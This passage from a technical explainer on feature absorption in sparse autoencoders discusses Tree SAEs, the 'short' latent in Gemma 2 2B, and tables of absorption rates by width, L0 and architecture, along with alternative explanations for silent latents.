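layered loss: 2 − 2s² − t²

The ordinary loss can reach zero with s = 0, so it does not penalize an unrelated parent latent. The layered loss counts the parent latent's similarity twice, which favors a parent latent that helps reconstruct the child concept.

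Perpendicular directions also require s² + t² to be at most 1, so the layered loss is lowest at s = 1, where the parent latent represents the child concept by itself. Cao and colleagues' result allows for this outcome. A parent latent with several children cannot point in all their directions at once, so the best compromise would include part of each, which is hedging again. So the rule linking the latents does not remove the pull on the parent latent's decoder.

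On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80, Tree SAEs had much less absorption than TopK autoencoders and about as much as Matryoshka ones. This supports the view that absorption depends on the sparsity gained by leaving a parent latent inactive. But the Tree SAEs had both the activation rule and the layered loss, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Training the same tree with and without the layered loss, under a TopK budget and then under an L1 penalty, would separate their effects. If absorption depends on reducing the number of active latents, the activation rule alone should reduce absorption under the TopK budget but have little effect under L1.

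The Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than the TopK autoencoders, so avoiding absorption does not always make reconstruction less accurate. However, because the links are fixed, a child latent assigned to a rarely active parent gets little training and may never fire. Cao and colleagues periodically move such latents to other parents, but they report that Tree SAEs still have more inactive latents than other designs and that some linked pairs remain unrelated in meaning.

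## Checking the explanation against autoencoders trained on language models

If the toy argument carries over to language models, four things should hold in a real autoencoder:

- The latent for a general concept has gaps, staying silent on some inputs that contain the concept.
- On those inputs, a more specific latent fires, and its decoder direction contains a component of the general concept.
- Gaps become more common as L0 falls, because a tighter limit makes it more valuable to leave the parent latent off.
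- Gaps become more common as width grows, because a wider autoencoder has more specific latents that can absorb the concept.

The best-studied case confirms the first two in detail. Evidence on the other two is mixed.

### The word "short" in Gemma 2 2B

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so a test needs a substitute for them. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letters of words and recorded its activation at each word. For every letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that detects a property by measuring an activation along one direction. The direction of the probe for S stands in for the parent feature.

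They then examined autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2. One of them, at layer 3, has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

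The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so the two latents contribute similar amounts of the S direction. In the toy model, a similarity of 0.12 corresponds to a child about eight times as strong as its parent.

Chanin and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the S component of latent 1085. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. The model's answer therefore depended on the latent's S component rather than on anything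 else the latent represents about the word.

### Counting absorbed words

To measure how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues first select a letter's main latents. They start with the best one and add another only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03, so that a split into uppercase and lowercase L does not count as absorption. They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but for which none of the main latents activate. A word counts as absorbed if one latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect on the model's answer at least 1.0 larger than any other latent's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

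In the Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the absorption rate rose as L0 fell and as width grew, as the toy argument predicts. Those autoencoders use JumpReLU, so Chanin and colleagues also trained some with an L1 penalty on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, and some with TopK on Llama. Absorption occurred in all of them, so it is not limited to one model or sparsity constraint. However, the L1 autoencoders all used the same sparsity coefficient, so they don't show how absorption changes with the strength of the penalty.

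The measured absorption rate is probably too low. The metric misses words on which the main latents fire weakly, and it requires a single dominant absorbing latent. If a latent for "short" and another for words beginning with "sh" each supplied half of the S direction, neither might be dominant enough to count. In the toy model with two overlapping children, an L1 penalty favored this kind of sharing.

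The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma. By about layer 18, the model has copied the letter from the word to the position where it gives its answer, so removing a latent at the word no longer has much effect.

### Sparsity and width in later measurements

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, adapted the measure to work at every layer and to detect partial and shared absorption. They also trained more than 200 autoencoders for comparison. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined 36 of these, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They counted a word as absorbed if the main latents did not fire and another latent supplied at least 40% of the letter's direction. The table gives their results for TopK, pooled over all words. Precision is the share of a main latent's firings that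 occur on words with the right first letter.

| Width | L0 | Absorbed words | Chance that the parent latent fires when a child latent does | Precision of the parent latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40 | 4% | 65% | 58% |
| 65,000 | 40 | 41% | 41% | 80% |
| 65,000 | 160 | 3% | 91% | 42% |
| 65,000 | 640 | 0% | 99% | 16% |

Both trends match the prediction from the toy argument. At an L0 of 40, absorption is ten times as common in the wide autoencoder as in the narrow one, and raising L0 to 160 nearly eliminates it. Absorption is zero in the last row, at an L0 of 640, but the typical main latent there fires on at least half the words for each of about nine different letters, so it has few gaps but is a poor detector.

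The autoencoders with an L1 penalty are harder to explain. Averaged over letters, their absorption rate never exceeded 7.8%, compared with 22–32% for the widest TopK autoencoders at an L0 of 20 to 40. In a strict hierarchy, an L1 penalty always rewards merging, so one might expect at least as much absorption. The rate was low partly because L1 autoencoders with an L0 below about 50 often had no real latent for the letter. Their main latents fired on only 9–70% of its words, and no other latent had absorbed the rest.

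Counting absorption only when the parent feature's latent does not fire at all may also miss absorption in L1 autoencoders. The earlier calculations predict that this latent fires weakly under an L1 penalty, but in most cases does not fire at all under an L0 penalty.

### Full and fractional absorption

Dalili and Mahdavi report two scores from the SAEBench procedure. Full absorption is the share of words on which none of the main latents activate and another latent supplies at least 40% of the letter's direction. Fractional absorption measures how much of the letter's direction other latents supply when the main latents supply too little, so it includes words on which the main latents activate weakly.

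For a published L1 autoencoder trained on Mistral-7B, fractional absorption was 66.1% and full absorption was 17.0%. For TopK autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120, fractional absorption was 21.7% and full absorption was 22.8%. This difference is expected if L1 mainly makes latents fire weakly, while TopK's limit on active latents mainly stops them from firing at all. But the autoencoders were trained on different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. Computing both scores for the L1 and TopK autoencoders in SAEBench would be a fairer test.

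The two scores also use different cutoffs. A latent must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with the probe to count towards fractional absorption, but only 0.025 to count towards full absorption. Chanin and colleagues found that most absorbing latents have a similarity between 0.05 and 0.15, so the fractional score leaves out many of them. That may be why TopK autoencoders with an L0 of 60 score lower on fractional absorption (11.6%) than on full absorption (22.0%).

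On GPT-2, the trend with L0 depends on the type of autoencoder. The next table gives full absorption for first letters.

| Width | TopK, L0 = 60 | TopK, L0 = 120 | TopK, L0 = 240 | BatchTopK, L0 = 60 | BatchTopK, L0 = 120 | BatchTopK, L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | 17.0% | 14.5% | 11.1% | 20.7% | 28.8% | 32.6% |
| 24,576 | 22.0% | 22.8% | 17.8% | 14.8% | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| 49,152 | 25.5% | 17.9% | 16.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% | 33.6% |

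At every width, TopK autoencoders have less absorption at an L0 of 240 than at 60, but BatchTopK autoencoders have more. Absorption rises steadily with width only for TopK at an L0 of 60, where the limit on active latents is tightest. This fits the idea that extra latents lead to absorption mainly when few can be active, but the BatchTopK results contradict the simple prediction that absorption falls when more latents can be active.

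Dalili and Mahdavi don't explain the rise. One possibility is that an L0 of 240 is too high for activations with 768 dimensions. In the toy models of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, an L0 that was too high also led to mixed latents. If so, a high score would reflect a different kind of mixing, which a higher L0 makes worse.

Matryoshka autoencoders show a similar rise, which may explain why two studies conflict. On Gemma at an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi found full absorption slightly lower for Matryoshka than for TopK at all three widths when L0 was 60, but much higher when L0 was 120 or 240. The nested loss penalizes a parent latent for staying inactive, but it may not prevent the mixing that a high L0 allows.

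### Hierarchies other than spelling

Spelling is an unusual hierarchy, since each word has only one first letter and thousands of words can share it. Bussmann and colleagues give an example based on meaning, from a small model trained on simple children's stories. An autoencoder with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, such as "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an autoencoder with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name now had its own latent. This is a single example, but it shows the effect of width more directly than an average over letters does.

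Dalili and Mahdavi measured absorption in ordinary text for ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, colors and animals. For TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120, fractional absorption averaged 52.7% and full absorption 25.0%. As L0 rose from 60 to 240, full absorption fell from 27.1% to 20.6% while fractional absorption rose from 49.2% to 54.3%. Parent latents may therefore go from inactive to weakly active as L0 rises, though the changes are no larger than the variation between training runs.

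These families may not all fit the toy model. The seven weekdays cover their parent completely, so the toy model predicts that the general latent will disappear altogether. If weekdays and months lie on circles, there may be no single parent direction to absorb, and the score would partly measure how an autoencoder divides a circle.

Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware autoencoder addresses both problems by arranging latents in groups of six and limiting the number of active groups. If a parent and child share a group, turning one off no longer frees a place for anything else. At an L0 of 120, full absorption for first letters fell to 8.7%, compared with 21.4% for BatchTopK, the best of the usual designs. For the concept families it fell to 10.9%, but they are a weaker test because each group counts as one unit there, so absorption inside a group isn't detected. The new design preserved the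 model's predictions slightly less well than TopK, scoring 98.7% compared with 99.6%.

Ordinary autoencoders preserve some hierarchies. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that latents for Reuters and for CNN fired mostly on words where a latent for news media also fired. Their test requires only 70% overlap, so the news media latent could still fail to fire on some words where the Reuters or CNN latent does. Such loose nesting is consistent with Dorrell's test on GPT-2, which found no strictly nested latents, and with Peng and colleagues' observation that parent latents return at large widths.

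### What the toy models leave out

In a toy model, the experimenter can compare every latent with the feature it should match. In a language model, a probe is a weaker standard, because its direction may differ from the one the model uses. The latents may also track a slightly different concept from the researcher's. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked for the most specific latent that covered each letter, it matched the letter closely in only 5% of 936 cases. Most of these latents responded to a letter near the start of the word, so the one for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox".

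The strengths of real features also vary together in unknown ways. In early layers, an activation depends mostly on the word itself, so the ratio between "short" and "starts with S" may be nearly constant, which favors full absorption. Later layers add more context, which could make the ratio vary and the absorption partial. Chanin and colleagues saw no clear pattern across layers, though their measure counts only full absorption. Their prompts also all ask about spelling, but the autoencoder is trained on ordinary text, where exceptions to the hierarchy may be more common.

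Autoencoders trained on language models leave a large reconstruction error. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports that TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders with 32 active latents explained only about 68% of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B's activations. A parent direction that no latent supplies may be part of the unexplained 32%.

Training is also imperfect. In the same experiment, the explained variance levelled off after about 40 million different activations, far fewer than most of the studies here used. Absorption may still have been changing, because it can develop with almost no change in the loss. The starting point also seems to matter. Across Dalili and Mahdavi's three TopK runs at an L0 of 120, which differed only in their random seed, fractional absorption for concept families had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.

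### Other reasons for a silent latent

A latent can miss examples of its concept without any absorption. The table lists the main alternatives and the evidence that separates them.

| Explanation | Does the probe detect the letter? | Does another latent supply the letter's direction? | Parent latent's reading before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Yes | Yes | Zero or below with ReLU, often positive with TopK |
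| Threshold set too high | Yes | No | Positive, just below the cutoff |
| Model does not represent the letter on this word | No | No | Low |
| Autoencoder has no latent for the letter | Yes | No single latent does | Low on many of the letter's words |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues found clear cases in which the model itself represented the letter only weakly. Their latent for B missed Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", and no other latent had absorbed the letter. For the most common kind of letter latent, the probe correctly classified only 36% of the words the latent missed, compared with 97% of those it covered. The absorption scores avoid mistaking weak representation for absorption by considering only words the probe classifies correctly.

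A threshold is harder to rule out as the reason the parent latent is silent. In TopK autoencoders with 20 active latents, the silent parent had a positive reading before the cutoff on 85–96% of the words where only a child latent fired, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. The parent was responding to the letter, but other latents had larger activations and filled the limit. This doesn't exclude absorption, because a merged latent's larger activation can also keep its parent below the cutoff. But with 80 or more active latents, the parent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so a slightly looser cutoff would not have turned it on.

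The encoder weights are less useful for checking the explanation than the toy model suggests, because the encoder directions of parent and child latents can be nearly perpendicular even when absorption occurs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions, while full absorption in the four-feature model gives a cosine similarity of −0.71. But if a child is eight times as strong as its parent, a small negative weight is enough to silence the parent latent. The similarity would then be about −0.12, or −0.08 if the parent had a hundred such children.

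A more direct test, which does not come from published work, would be to set the parent latent to its usual activation on a word where it is inactive, leaving the other latents unchanged. If the latent was inactive because its threshold was too high, the reconstruction was missing the letter's direction, so adding it should reduce the error. If a child latent had absorbed the parent, the reconstruction already contained that direction, so adding it again should increase the error.
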